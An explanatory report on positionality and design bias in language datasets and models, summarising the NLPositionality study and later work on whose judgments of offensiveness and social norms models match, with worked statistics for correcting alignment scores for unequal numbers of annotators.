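# Making language models inclusive of minority groups when datasets carry their makers' viewpoints

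## What positionality and design bias mean

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that builds software for human language, such as speech recognizers, chatbots and filters that flag abusive posts. Nearly all of this software learns from datasets, which are collections of texts or recordings, often with labels people have attached, such as "offensive" or "not offensive". The choice of texts, the meaning of the labels and the selection of people who apply them can make a dataset, and any system that learns from it, fit some populations better than others. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured this fit for hate speech and social norms and found the closest match with Western, White, college-educated and younger people.

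### Positionality

Positionality is the viewpoint a person holds because of their identity, background and experience. The term comes from qualitative social science, where researchers state their own position so that readers can judge the viewpoint behind the research. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, trace the idea to a 1988 essay by the feminist scholar Donna Haraway. She attacked what she called the "god trick", the habit of presenting knowledge as though nobody in particular had produced it.

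Having a positionality is not a fault. A project page from the MIT Media Lab gives the example of a tomato, which botanists class as a fruit, nutritionists class as a vegetable, and the makers of the image dataset ImageNet filed under "miscellaneous". None of them made a mistake, because they were sorting for different purposes.

Cambo and Gergle applied the term to models, defining a model's positionality as its social and cultural position relative to the people who build it, label its data, use it or are affected by its decisions. Researchers find that position by giving the model and various people the same task and comparing the answers. Santy and colleagues extended the term to datasets, since labels record people's judgments. In both cases, positionality describes whose opinions the labels or outputs match, and doesn't imply that the dataset or model holds opinions itself.

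### Design bias and social bias

A dataset or model has design bias when its makers' choices cause it to work better for some populations than for others. Social bias is a prejudice or stereotype that already exists in society and enters a system through its training data.

The distinction goes back to a 1996 classification by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who used "bias" only for discrimination that is both systematic and unfair. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) summarizes the classification's three sources of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes, and technical bias comes from technical constraints and decisions. Emergent bias appears when people use a system outside the context it was designed for, for example with a different population. Santy and colleagues class social bias as pre-existing and design bias as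 emergent. The contrast between the two holds reasonably well, but "emergent" fits design bias only loosely, because some of the choices they list, such as how to preprocess data or what objective to train for, look more like technical bias.

A model that links "doctor" with men shows social bias. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examined how six image generators depict hospital professions. All six drew every nurse as a woman, and five drew surgeons as men in 92 to 100% of images. Women make up about 17% of surgeons in the UK, so most of the models exaggerated an existing imbalance.

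A product can show design bias by working worse for some groups than for others, even if it expresses no stereotype about them. In *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, Tatman (2017) checked the captions of 80 speakers reading word lists, with eight men and eight women from each of five dialect regions. The captions had more errors for women than for men, and more for Scottish speakers than for Americans or New Zealanders.

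The evidence for this standard example is mixed, though. Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, found no reliable gender gap in YouTube's captions or Bing's recognizer. According to *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), most studies of gender gaps find more errors on female speech. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recognizers on two collections of recordings. They found a negligible gender gap on one collection, but on the second, one model's error rate was 2.4 times as high for one gender as for the other.

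The evidence is firmer for race, where Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine speech recognizers. Developers cannot count on progress to remove such gaps. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites an evaluation of 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 in which the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

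A single output can also show both social bias and design bias. Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, tested Perspective API, a widely used service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. The learned association between an Indian ethnic group and abuse is a social bias. It also leads to design bias, because a filter would more readily remove harmless posts mentioning Tamils, so the product would work less well for them.

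### How each step in making a dataset can exclude people

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the word "presstitute", a blend of "press" and "prostitute" that Indian social media users aim at journalists. Perspective scored a sentence with "presstitutes" at 0.18 and the same sentence with "prostitutes in the press" at 0.71. The researchers had no access to Perspective's training data, so they could not tell which of seven steps in its development caused the low score.

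Building a dataset starts with choosing texts. A team in the United States that collects American English comments may never see the word. Search terms also limit which texts are collected. Bender and Friedman describe a hate speech dataset whose makers found tweets by searching for terms suggested in feminist Facebook groups and terms they chose by intuition. Automatic filters then remove more texts. Mojarad and Tang cite a finding that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in open training collections, and that common quality filters discard it more often than mainstream American English.

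Next the team defines the task. One definition that Santy and colleagues quote limits hate speech to abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. "Presstitute" targets journalists, an occupational group, so it arguably falls outside this definition even when everyone involved understands the word. A broader category like "toxic" would include it.

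The instructions given to annotators, the people who label the texts, also affect the labels. Ghosh and colleagues let their annotators answer that they did not know a word. Without that option, someone who has never seen "presstitute" has to guess, and may well guess that it is harmless. Instructions also determine whether annotators give their own reaction or apply a platform's policy. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Whose Ground Truth?* that either can be legitimate, depending on what the dataset is for.

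The choice of annotators determines whether any of them know a given word. When Ghosh and colleagues recruited raters in India, those raters judged the group of words that included "presstitute" to be offensive, though less so than the strongest insults. These raters also had their own social positions, and the researchers warn that the pool may overrepresent the middle class, upper castes and a few states with technology hubs.

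Aggregation merges several annotators' labels into one. Suppose five people label the sentence, and only one of them knows the insult. A majority vote records "not offensive", four to one, and the published dataset doesn't show that anyone disagreed. Cambo and Gergle note that even the slightest majority becomes the definitive truth for the learning algorithm. Teams often check agreement before they aggregate, but the field has no standard threshold for rejecting labels, so teams use their discretion here too.

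Developers usually start training from a model that has already learned from a large body of general text, so their model inherits the gaps in that text. Ghosh and colleagues trained a toxicity model and identified 120 words that it was likely to misjudge. They then deleted every training comment containing any of those words and trained again. Bias got worse on most of their measures. They concluded that the pretrained model they had started from was probably responsible. If so, a team can clean its own dataset and still release a biased model.

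Evaluation can hide these biases. If the test items come from the same texts and annotators as the training data, "presstitute" is either missing or mislabeled, and where it is mislabeled, a model that correctly flags it loses a point. Evaluation can also hide bias in speech recognition. All nine recognizers that Ginjala and colleagues tested had error rates of 1.5 to 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a standard test set with no demographic information about its speakers. A developer who used only LibriSpeech could not have detected a gap between groups.

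### Labels, correlation and agreement

To compare a group's judgments with a dataset, researchers turn labels into numbers, for example 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive". They ask several members of the group to label the same items and average their answers. They then rely mainly on two statistics to make the comparison.

A group's alignment score is the Pearson correlation, written r, between its average ratings and a dataset's labels or a model's predictions. Pearson's r measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, from 1 (a perfect linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (a perfect inverse one).

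Krippendorff's alpha measures how much annotators agree. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

An invented dataset has four items and two Indian annotators. In one case both annotators know the word "presstitute", and in the other only one does.

| Item | Dataset label | Average if both know the word | Average if one knows it |
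|---|---|---|---|
| A common English insult | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A threat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A greeting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A sentence with "presstitutes" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Pearson's r with the dataset** | | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| **Krippendorff's alpha** | | 1 | 0.53 |

To get the 0.58, we subtract each column's mean from its entries, multiply the results item by item and add the products, which gives 0.5. We then divide by a measure of how widely the two columns spread, the square root of 1 × 0.75, or 0.87. To get the alpha of 0.53, we start with the share of items on which the annotators disagree, which is one in four, or 0.25. Their eight ratings contain five 1s and three 0s, so two ratings drawn at random would differ with probability 0.536. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.536, or 0.53.

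The dataset looks better aligned with the pair in which one annotator does not know the insult. A high correlation therefore does not prove that a dataset captures what a group knows, and it should be read together with alpha. Uniform shifts also don't affect correlation. If a group rated every item 0.3 points more offensive than the dataset does, r would still be 1, but a filter with a fixed cutoff could let through many posts the group wants removed.

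### Three meanings of "inclusive"

People who call a language system inclusive may mean that it is as accurate on a group's language as on other groups' language, that its outputs agree with the group's judgments, or that the group had a say in its design. In practice, a system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

If annotators misread ordinary African American English as aggressive, a toxicity filter that matches their labels will remove posts that the dialect's speakers find harmless. This can happen even if the filter is 90% accurate on posts in African American English and 90% accurate on all other posts, because accuracy is measured against those labels. Conversely, a voice assistant's judgments of what is offensive might match a group's even though it transcribes the group's speech incorrectly.

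A recognizer can also be about equally accurate for every group and still be bad for all of them. Among the nine recognizers, an older model called Wav2Vec2 had the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups, yet it got 41.6% of words wrong for Black speakers. Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model, had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers, about three times its 2.79% for White speakers. Black users would still be far better off with Qwen3-1.7B. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside the relative gap, which seems the minimum.

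A model can also agree with a group that had no say in its design. A company can hire Indian annotators and train a model that matches their ratings without asking them which categories the system should have. Denton and colleagues describe how crowdworkers given an ambiguous task tend to guess what the client wants instead of questioning the categories. Training a model on a group's labels also does not guarantee that it will agree with that group. Cambo and Gergle cite toxicity research in which some models trained only on women's labels still matched men's labels more closely. They attribute this to biases built into learning algorithms. Women in one such dataset also agreed with one another less than men did, which may be part of the explanation.

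None of the three meanings requires one system to serve everyone. Santy and colleagues argue that specialized resources count as inclusive, and cite MasakhaNER, a dataset for recognizing names in African languages, as an example.

The term "minority" is also ambiguous, because a group can be small in number, underrepresented in the data, or marginalized, meaning it has little social power. People with doctorates are few but hardly marginalized. Women are about half the population, yet men produced roughly 69% of the speech in TIMIT, a widely distributed speech collection that Tatman examined. India has more people than any other country, but a toxicity dataset can still omit insults used there. Design bias can harm all three kinds of group, but the remedies differ. More data may be enough for a group that is only underrepresented, while a marginalized group may also need a say in what the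 system is for.

### What the 2023 study left open

Santy and colleagues recommended more diverse development teams, which they said could reduce design bias, but they did not test this. Their study compared groups of annotators on existing datasets, so it cannot show whether reducing the bias requires different people to build the datasets or whether the same people could reduce it by working differently.

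It is also unclear how design bias appears in other language tasks. The study covered two tasks with simple rating scales, and the researchers doubted that their method would extend easily to systems that generate text or to tasks with more complicated instructions, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Third, the study can show only a limited amount about each group. It drew on 1,096 online volunteers from 87 countries and averaged the ratings within each group. Some groups had few volunteers, so their averages may reflect who happened to take part. Even a precise average can hide people who disagree with the rest of their group.

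## How to measure whose judgments a dataset or model matches

Santy and colleagues had people of known backgrounds rate items from existing datasets, then compared these ratings with the original labels and with the outputs of several models. This method requires only the items and their labels or outputs, so an outsider can apply it to a commercial product without knowing how the company built it.

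### The procedure

The team chose 300 items from each of two datasets. Social Chemistry pairs short descriptions of everyday actions, such as "telling a woman what to do", with crowdworkers' judgments of how acceptable they are. DynaHate contains hateful and harmless posts, many of which annotators wrote to be hard for software to classify. The team kept only Social Chemistry actions on which the original annotators expected the public to split about evenly, and balanced them across types of moral concern, such as fairness and loyalty. They took the DynaHate posts from the rounds in which annotators had written subtle, implicit hate. Half of these posts were hateful, with the targeted groups equally represented.

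Contested items make differences between groups visible, but the scores don't describe ordinary posts, on which agreement is presumably higher. The selection also depends on the original annotators' views, so it leaves out any action they considered uncontroversial, even if people in another country argue about it. A team measuring its own system could add a random sample of ordinary items and report the two sets of scores separately.

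The team recruited raters through LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in online experiments to learn something about themselves. The first study, titled "Could you live with an AI and its morals?", went online in April 2022. By May 25, 2023, the team had collected 16,299 annotations: 11,294 ratings of actions from 612 people and 5,005 ratings of posts from 484 people.

Volunteers have advantages over paid workers. Most workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a common source of paid annotators, live in the United States or India, while LabintheWild's volunteers come from many more countries. Earlier research found that these volunteers give data at least as good as paid workers do, and they can keep supplying free ratings for years. But the researchers cannot control who takes part. People who had lived longest in English-speaking countries supplied 73% of the ratings of actions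 and 80% of the ratings of posts. Everyone in the sample also had internet access and an interest in this kind of quiz.

Volunteers gave consent and then filled in a form covering characteristics such as age, education, religion and native language. The only required answer was the country where they had lived longest. The form asked about ethnicity only if the person was in the United States, so the study's ethnicity scores don't describe, for example, Black people in Britain or Nigeria. Volunteers then either rated 25 actions on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good" or labelled about 15 posts as "hate speech", "not hate speech" or "not sure". A third of the items each person saw had not yet been rated by anyone in their demographic, and another third had. This method spreads a group's ratings over many items while still collecting several ratings for some of them.

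The annotation setup followed the original datasets as closely as possible, so that differences in the ratings would come from the people and not from the question. However, after each answer, the site showed the volunteer how the AI and other participants from the same country had responded. This feedback helps attract volunteers, but it may also pull their later answers toward the ones they have just seen. Anyone repeating the study could withhold the feedback until the end.

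The researchers calculated alignment scores by correlating each group's average ratings with the dataset's labels and with each model's outputs. For models, they used the output probability where there was one, and the chosen category for GPT-4. They also computed Krippendorff's alpha within each group. With 49 groups in their table, some correlations would pass an ordinary significance threshold by luck, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the threshold from 0.001 to about 0.00002. They then ranked the groups within each category, such as age or religion.

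The significance test evaluates only whether a group's correlation differs from zero. Ranking the groups requires a second test of whether their correlations differ from each other.

### What the scores were in 2023

For actions, the study covered Delphi, a model built to make moral judgments, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. For posts, it covered GPT-4 again and three hate speech or toxicity detectors: Perspective API, Rewire API and HateRoBERTa. These are some of the scores that Santy and colleagues reported:

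| Group | Social Chemistry | GPT-4, actions | DynaHate | Perspective API | GPT-4, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in an English-speaking country | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Lived longest in a "Confucian" country | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Lived longest in an "African-Islamic" country | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| White | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
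| Asian or Asian American | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Black or African American | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Latino, Latina or Hispanic | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Men | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Nonbinary people | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
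| Other native languages | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The country groups come from the World Values Survey, which clusters countries by their values. Its "Confucian" cluster covers East Asian countries such as China and Japan.

The main finding, a closer match with Western, White, college-educated and younger people, describes the two datasets well. Nonbinary people's judgments matched both datasets and every model less closely than men's or women's did, and non-native speakers of English always matched less closely than native speakers. But nonbinary volunteers gave only 329 ratings of posts, about one per post, compared with nearly eight per post from women. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, and noise alone lowers a correlation.

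The models fit the headline finding less well. Perspective API matched white annotators least of any ethnic group, which the researchers called unexpected. On posts, GPT-4 matched people who had lived longest in Confucian countries better than people from English-speaking ones. Delphi matched people from the Baltic countries at 0.72 and people from English-speaking countries at 0.61. Some of the other exceptions are probably accidents of small samples. The correlation of 0.77 between DynaHate and residents of West and South Asia came from 21 ratings, and the 0.75 between GPT-4 and Baltic residents came from 14. Neither was statistically significant, yet both groups come first in their rankings. Setting a minimum number of ratings before ranking groups would be sensible.

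The volunteers and GPT-4 also answered different questions about the posts, which affects that whole column for GPT-4. The volunteers were told that profanity alone is not hate speech, with a complaint about a "shitty camera" as an example. GPT-4 was asked whether the text contained "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or unreasonable language", which arguably includes that complaint. Some of the gap between GPT-4's scores on actions and on posts may therefore come from the wording. Perspective API has a similar mismatch, because it was built to score toxicity, which is broader than hate speech. A repeat of the study should ask people and models the same question.

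Santy and colleagues list further limits. Demographics are only a rough proxy for positionality, and a person's attitudes or beliefs might capture it better. The analysis takes one characteristic at a time, so it cannot show whether, for example, older Black women differ from both older people and Black people in general. A single scale is also too simple to fully measure something as complicated as social acceptability. The researchers also disclose that they all lived in the United States and that they assumed positionality can be quantified.

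### Why datasets resemble their annotators

The groups whose judgments best matched each dataset were broadly the groups that had labeled it. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely White, college-educated women from the United States in their thirties. DynaHate's annotators were mostly White, British, native English speakers aged 18 to 29, and most were women. Santy and colleagues suggest that annotators fill in missing context with assumptions from their own lives, and that these assumptions end up in the labels.

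That is plausible, but the correlations can't establish it. A dataset's texts and instructions can also give it a Western viewpoint. DynaHate's annotators wrote many of its posts, so their idea of hate speech shaped the posts as well as the labels. The groups that match best also often have the most volunteers, so their averages are the least noisy.

Annotators' demographics also do not always predict which groups a dataset matches best. Based on its annotators' ages, Social Chemistry should have matched volunteers in their thirties best, but they scored 0.66, below volunteers in their twenties (0.74) and fifties (0.69). Men matched DynaHate slightly better than women did, although women had done most of the labeling. To show that annotators' demographics affect the labels, researchers would have to keep the items and instructions fixed and change only the annotators.

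### Whose sense of offensiveness newer models match

The 2023 model scores are out of date because developers have since replaced GPT-4 several times. Later studies mostly still compare a model with groups of annotators, but they use better statistics.

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reused the LabintheWild ratings of posts together with four other datasets, about 219,000 annotations in all. On the LabintheWild data, GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.66 with White annotators, 0.65 with Asian, 0.59 with Hispanic and 0.41 with Black annotators. The paper also tested whether two groups' correlations differ from each other, which the 2023 study had not done. With each group's ratings averaged, only the gap between White and Black annotators held up in all five datasets, both for GPT-4o mini and for Google's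 Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models matched women better than men in four datasets and men better than women in the fifth.

The study also considered what else might produce such gaps. Some items are harder to judge, some annotators take offense more readily, and some groups agree more among themselves. A statistical model that used only gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset explained very little of whether an AI model and an annotator gave the same label (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means it explains nothing). Adding the other factors raised this to 0.213, which somewhat overstates their role because some of the increase comes from a control for the annotator's own label. The disadvantage for Black annotators grew slightly after these additions.

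*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs et al., 2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on POPQUORN, a dataset that records annotators' demographics, and measured how far each model's ratings were from each annotator's on a five-point scale. On offensiveness, the models were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators than from White ones, and about 0.01 points further for each additional year of age. If the age effect is linear, the models would be roughly 0.4 points further from a 65-year-old than from a 25-year-old, a larger gap than for race. Gender had no significant effect. On politeness, the models were closer to people with degrees than to people who had not finished high school, but the latter group supplied only 76 ratings. The researchers stress that the effects are small, and they could not identify a single default persona.

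A larger study from September 2026, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), tested 23 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families. It compared whole distributions of answers instead of averages, because averages can hide disagreement. In one of its examples, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment on a five-point offensiveness scale. Two men chose the second point and two the third, while two women chose the first point, one the third and one the fifth. The two groups had the same average, although the women disagreed far more.

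Their similarity score reflects this. It compares the share of answers at or below each point on the scale, which is 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 for the men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1 for the women. The absolute differences between the two groups' shares sum to 1. Dividing by 4, the largest possible sum, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match.

When the prompt mentioned no demographics, every instruction-tuned model (one with further training to follow requests) matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the answers by one point on the scale. The racial ordering among these models remained after a correction for unequal group sizes, although the gaps shrank. When ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy were pooled,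 every model was closest to college-educated annotators. The models again matched men and women almost equally. Most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest annotators, while base models, which lack that further training, were generally closest to the oldest.

These three studies agree on race and mostly on gender, but they are not fully independent. All three take at least some of their data from POPQUORN, whose annotators are largely White.

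The most recent commercial models have had less testing of this kind. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a model preserves the judgments that a pool of annotators shares. On a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed against the whole pool but failed against Latinx annotators. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, was the only one to pass in all 13 demographic groups. These results show that a model can pass on the pooled ratings and still fail for a group within them, though one dataset is thin evidence that these models serve Latinx people worse.

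*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's labels for the same item. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. A filter that matched White annotators perfectly would therefore still disagree with many White users. A small average difference between groups can still matter to a platform that judges millions of posts, because individual differences tend to cancel out over many people and a consistent group difference does not.

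### Telling a model whose view to take

Occhipinti and colleagues tried to correct mismatches by telling models which group to answer for. For instruction-tuned models, this tended to help the groups they already matched. Asking a model to rate offensiveness as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074 on average, and asking it to answer as a Black woman lowered its similarity to Black women by 0.087.

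The models seem to have applied a stereotype of who takes offense. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Base models improved for every group, so instruction tuning may be a source of the problem.

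More encouragingly, Wang and colleagues found that giving a model the annotator's profile reduced its average squared error in predicting group ratings from 0.263 to 0.230. But that figure is an average over all the groups, so the error could have increased for some of them. Teams that want to use such prompts should check the model's predictions against real ratings from each group they name.

### Whose social norms newer models match

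*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) is the best recent comparison for social norms and covers far more countries than the 2023 study. It used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each placing an everyday behavior such as laughing or flirting in a particular situation. The models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

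When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, which came second for the fourth model. The models seem to default to their own picture of American norms, which was not especially accurate. When the researchers compared the same answers with the actual survey results, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, depending on the model. The survey samples were not nationally representative and averaged 70% students, so the exact ranks deserve some caution.

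Even when a society was named, all four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. For a typical scenario, their estimates were also only weakly correlated with how strict each society was, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in the first two. Errors were smaller for more developed societies, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

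*EvalMORAAL* (2025) gives much higher figures. It compared 20 models with moral surveys from 64 countries and found correlations of about 0.82 for Western countries and 0.61 for the rest. The results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Eriksson and colleagues compared societies on one scenario at a time, so a model that gave every society the same answer would get no credit. *EvalMORAAL* covered 23 moral topics, and a model can presumably score well across topics by knowing which acts most people condemn. The stricter measure used by Eriksson and colleagues is therefore the better test of whether a model understands differences between cultures.

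Changing the developer or the language doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that Chinese models also lean toward US values. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in local languages, which raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. When they gave the same Arabic questionnaire to people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, the two groups answered differently, but none of the four models reproduced that difference in English or Arabic.

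## How to check that a gap between groups is not caused by too few annotators

The 2023 group alignment scores compare averages based on very different numbers of ratings. White volunteers gave about ten ratings for each of the 300 Social Chemistry actions, Black volunteers about one and a half, and people from Latin America just under one. Ten ratings give a fair estimate of what a group thinks, but an average based on only one rating is noisy because it reflects one person's opinion. This noise lowers correlations, so two groups with identical views can still get different scores. A team should rule out this effect before it attributes a gap to design bias.

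### Why an average of few ratings correlates less

Each rating reflects the group's view of an item plus the rater's personal departure from that view. These departures are unrelated to the dataset's labels, so they spread the ratings out without bringing them closer to the labels. This lowers Pearson's r, which divides by the spread. Averaging several people's ratings of each item helps because their departures partly cancel out. With k raters per item, the variance that departures add shrinks to 1/k of what it would be with one rater.

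Suppose the group's views have a variance of 1 across items, and individual annotators' departures from those views also have a variance of 1. With one rating per item, the group's views make up half of the total variance, so the measured correlation is √0.5, or 0.71, times the true one. Averaging four ratings per item reduces the variance from departures to 0.25, so the group's views make up 80% of the total and the factor rises to 0.89. If the true correlation between the dataset's labels and the group's views were 0.8, the measured correlation would be 0.57 with one rating per item and 0.72 with four.

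The share of variance that comes from the group's views is the reliability of a single rating, written ρ. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

R_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The square root of R_k is the reliability ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach with these averages. Dividing a measured score r by this ceiling, r/√R_k, estimates the score we would see if the group had supplied unlimited ratings. Noise in the dataset's own labels also lowers scores, but by about the same factor for every group, so it cannot cause a gap between groups.

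The formula predicts real data well. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, twice had 13 people rate how similar the words in each of 353 pairs were. Between the two rounds, the reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts for those averages. The predictions stayed close to the measured values for averages of up to 13 ratings, even when the researchers estimated ρ from only two ratings per pair. However, the formula applies to averages, and the researchers knew of no equivalent for majority votes.

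Many studies still don't report the highest score a model could reach given how much annotators disagree. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) warns that disagreement limits how well any model can score on its datasets, but does not report how much its annotators disagreed, so readers can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or the ratings.

### Correcting the 2023 scores

Santy and colleagues published each group's number of ratings, alpha and alignment score, which are enough for a rough correction. The ceilings and corrected scores below are this report's approximations from those figures, not results of the study. They use alpha in place of ρ and the number of ratings divided by 300 in place of k.

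| Group | Ratings per action | Alpha | Ceiling | Reported score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.3 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Black or African American | 1.6 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Lived longest in an English-speaking country | 27.6 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Lived longest in Latin America | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Native English speakers | 24.5 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
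| Other native languages | 7.2 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Lived longest in an "African-Islamic" country | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.18 |

The gap between White and Black volunteers disappears, and so does the much larger gap between English-speaking countries and Latin America. The score for nonbinary volunteers, which was the lowest of any gender, rises from 0.60 to about 0.74, compared with 0.76 for both men and women. The gap between native and non-native speakers of English only shrinks, from 0.14 to 0.09. This is also the most reliable of the comparisons, because both groups supplied at least seven ratings per action.

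The corrected scores don't show that Social Chemistry fits Black or Latin American people as well as it fits White people, because scores for groups this small depend heavily on assumptions. Dividing by 300 assumes that every action had ratings from every group. If Latin American ratings fell on actions at random, about 39% of the actions had none and dropped out of the correlation, while the rest had about 1.5 each. Using 1.5 for k lowers the corrected score from 0.80 to 0.69. That is probably too low, because actions with a single rating add more noise than actions with several ratings remove. Calculating the noise for each action separately gives about 0.72. For Black volunteers, the same two steps lower the score from 0.77 to 0.74 and then return it to 0.77.

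The African-Islamic score of 1.18 is impossible, since no correlation can exceed 1. Alpha is calculated only from actions that two or more people from the group rated, probably fewer than a hundred, so the 0.20 is a shaky estimate. The correction magnifies any error in it. If the true reliability were 0.5, the corrected score would be 0.75. A result above 1 usually means the reliability estimate is too low, and the remedy is to collect more ratings.

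The correction also doesn't account for chance in who took part. If Latin American volunteers rated as many actions as the average participant, their 281 ratings came from about 15 people. To see how much the score depends on which people took part, a team can use the bootstrap: draw many new samples of the same size from the people in the group, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score for each sample. The team should resample people, keeping all of each person's ratings together, rather than single ratings, because one person's ratings all reflect that person's habits.

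### Calculating the ceiling from individual ratings

A team with its own raw data can calculate the ceiling without alpha or an assumption about how the ratings are distributed. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling for datasets in which some items have more ratings than others and some provoke more disagreement. The team first calculates the variance of the items' average ratings. It then estimates the noise in each item's average by dividing the variance of that item's individual ratings by the number of ratings. Subtracting the mean of these noise estimates from the variance of the averages leaves the variance that a perfect predictor could explain. To get the ceiling, the team divides this remainder by the variance of the averages and takes the square root. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives essentially the same limit for tests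 in which people vote on quality.

To check the method, Cumlin split the raters of four datasets into halves and treated each half as a separate study. The squared ceiling from one half should equal the correlation between the two halves. The two values were close for three datasets (e.g. 0.734 and 0.728 for film ratings) and further apart for speech ratings (0.258 and 0.297). A common shortcut is to draw half of the raters at random many times and average the resulting correlations. For the same speech ratings, this gave a reliability of 0.72, which is too high, probably because the samples being compared shared some ratings.

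Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. Most groups in the 2023 study fall short of this. For actions, only one of the nine country groups (English-speaking countries) and two of the ethnic groups (White and Asian volunteers) averaged three ratings per item. For posts, White volunteers were the only ethnic group that did.

A low ceiling does not always fully explain a low score. Cumlin tested a model that predicts how good a recording sounds. On recordings with bursts of distortion, its predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at only 0.39, and the ceiling was 0.70. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.56, far below the 0.92 that the same calculation gives for all recordings together. Noisy ratings explain part of the low score on distorted recordings, but the model is also worse at judging them.

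### Drawing equal numbers of raters

A more direct test removes the imbalance instead of correcting for it. For each item, the team randomly draws the same number of raters from every group and calculates the alignment scores from those raters alone. It repeats the draw many times and averages the gaps.

Occhipinti and colleagues used this test to check their finding that language models match White annotators best. Because many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, they drew one rating per group for each text and averaged the results over 20 draws. Among base models, the gaps shrank sharply and a few reversed, so most of the original differences had come from the number of annotators. Among instruction-tuned models, the racial gaps shrank but stayed in the same direction in every model, which is good evidence that they are not just caused by having too few annotators. The researchers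 therefore interpret the order of the groups but not the size of the gaps.

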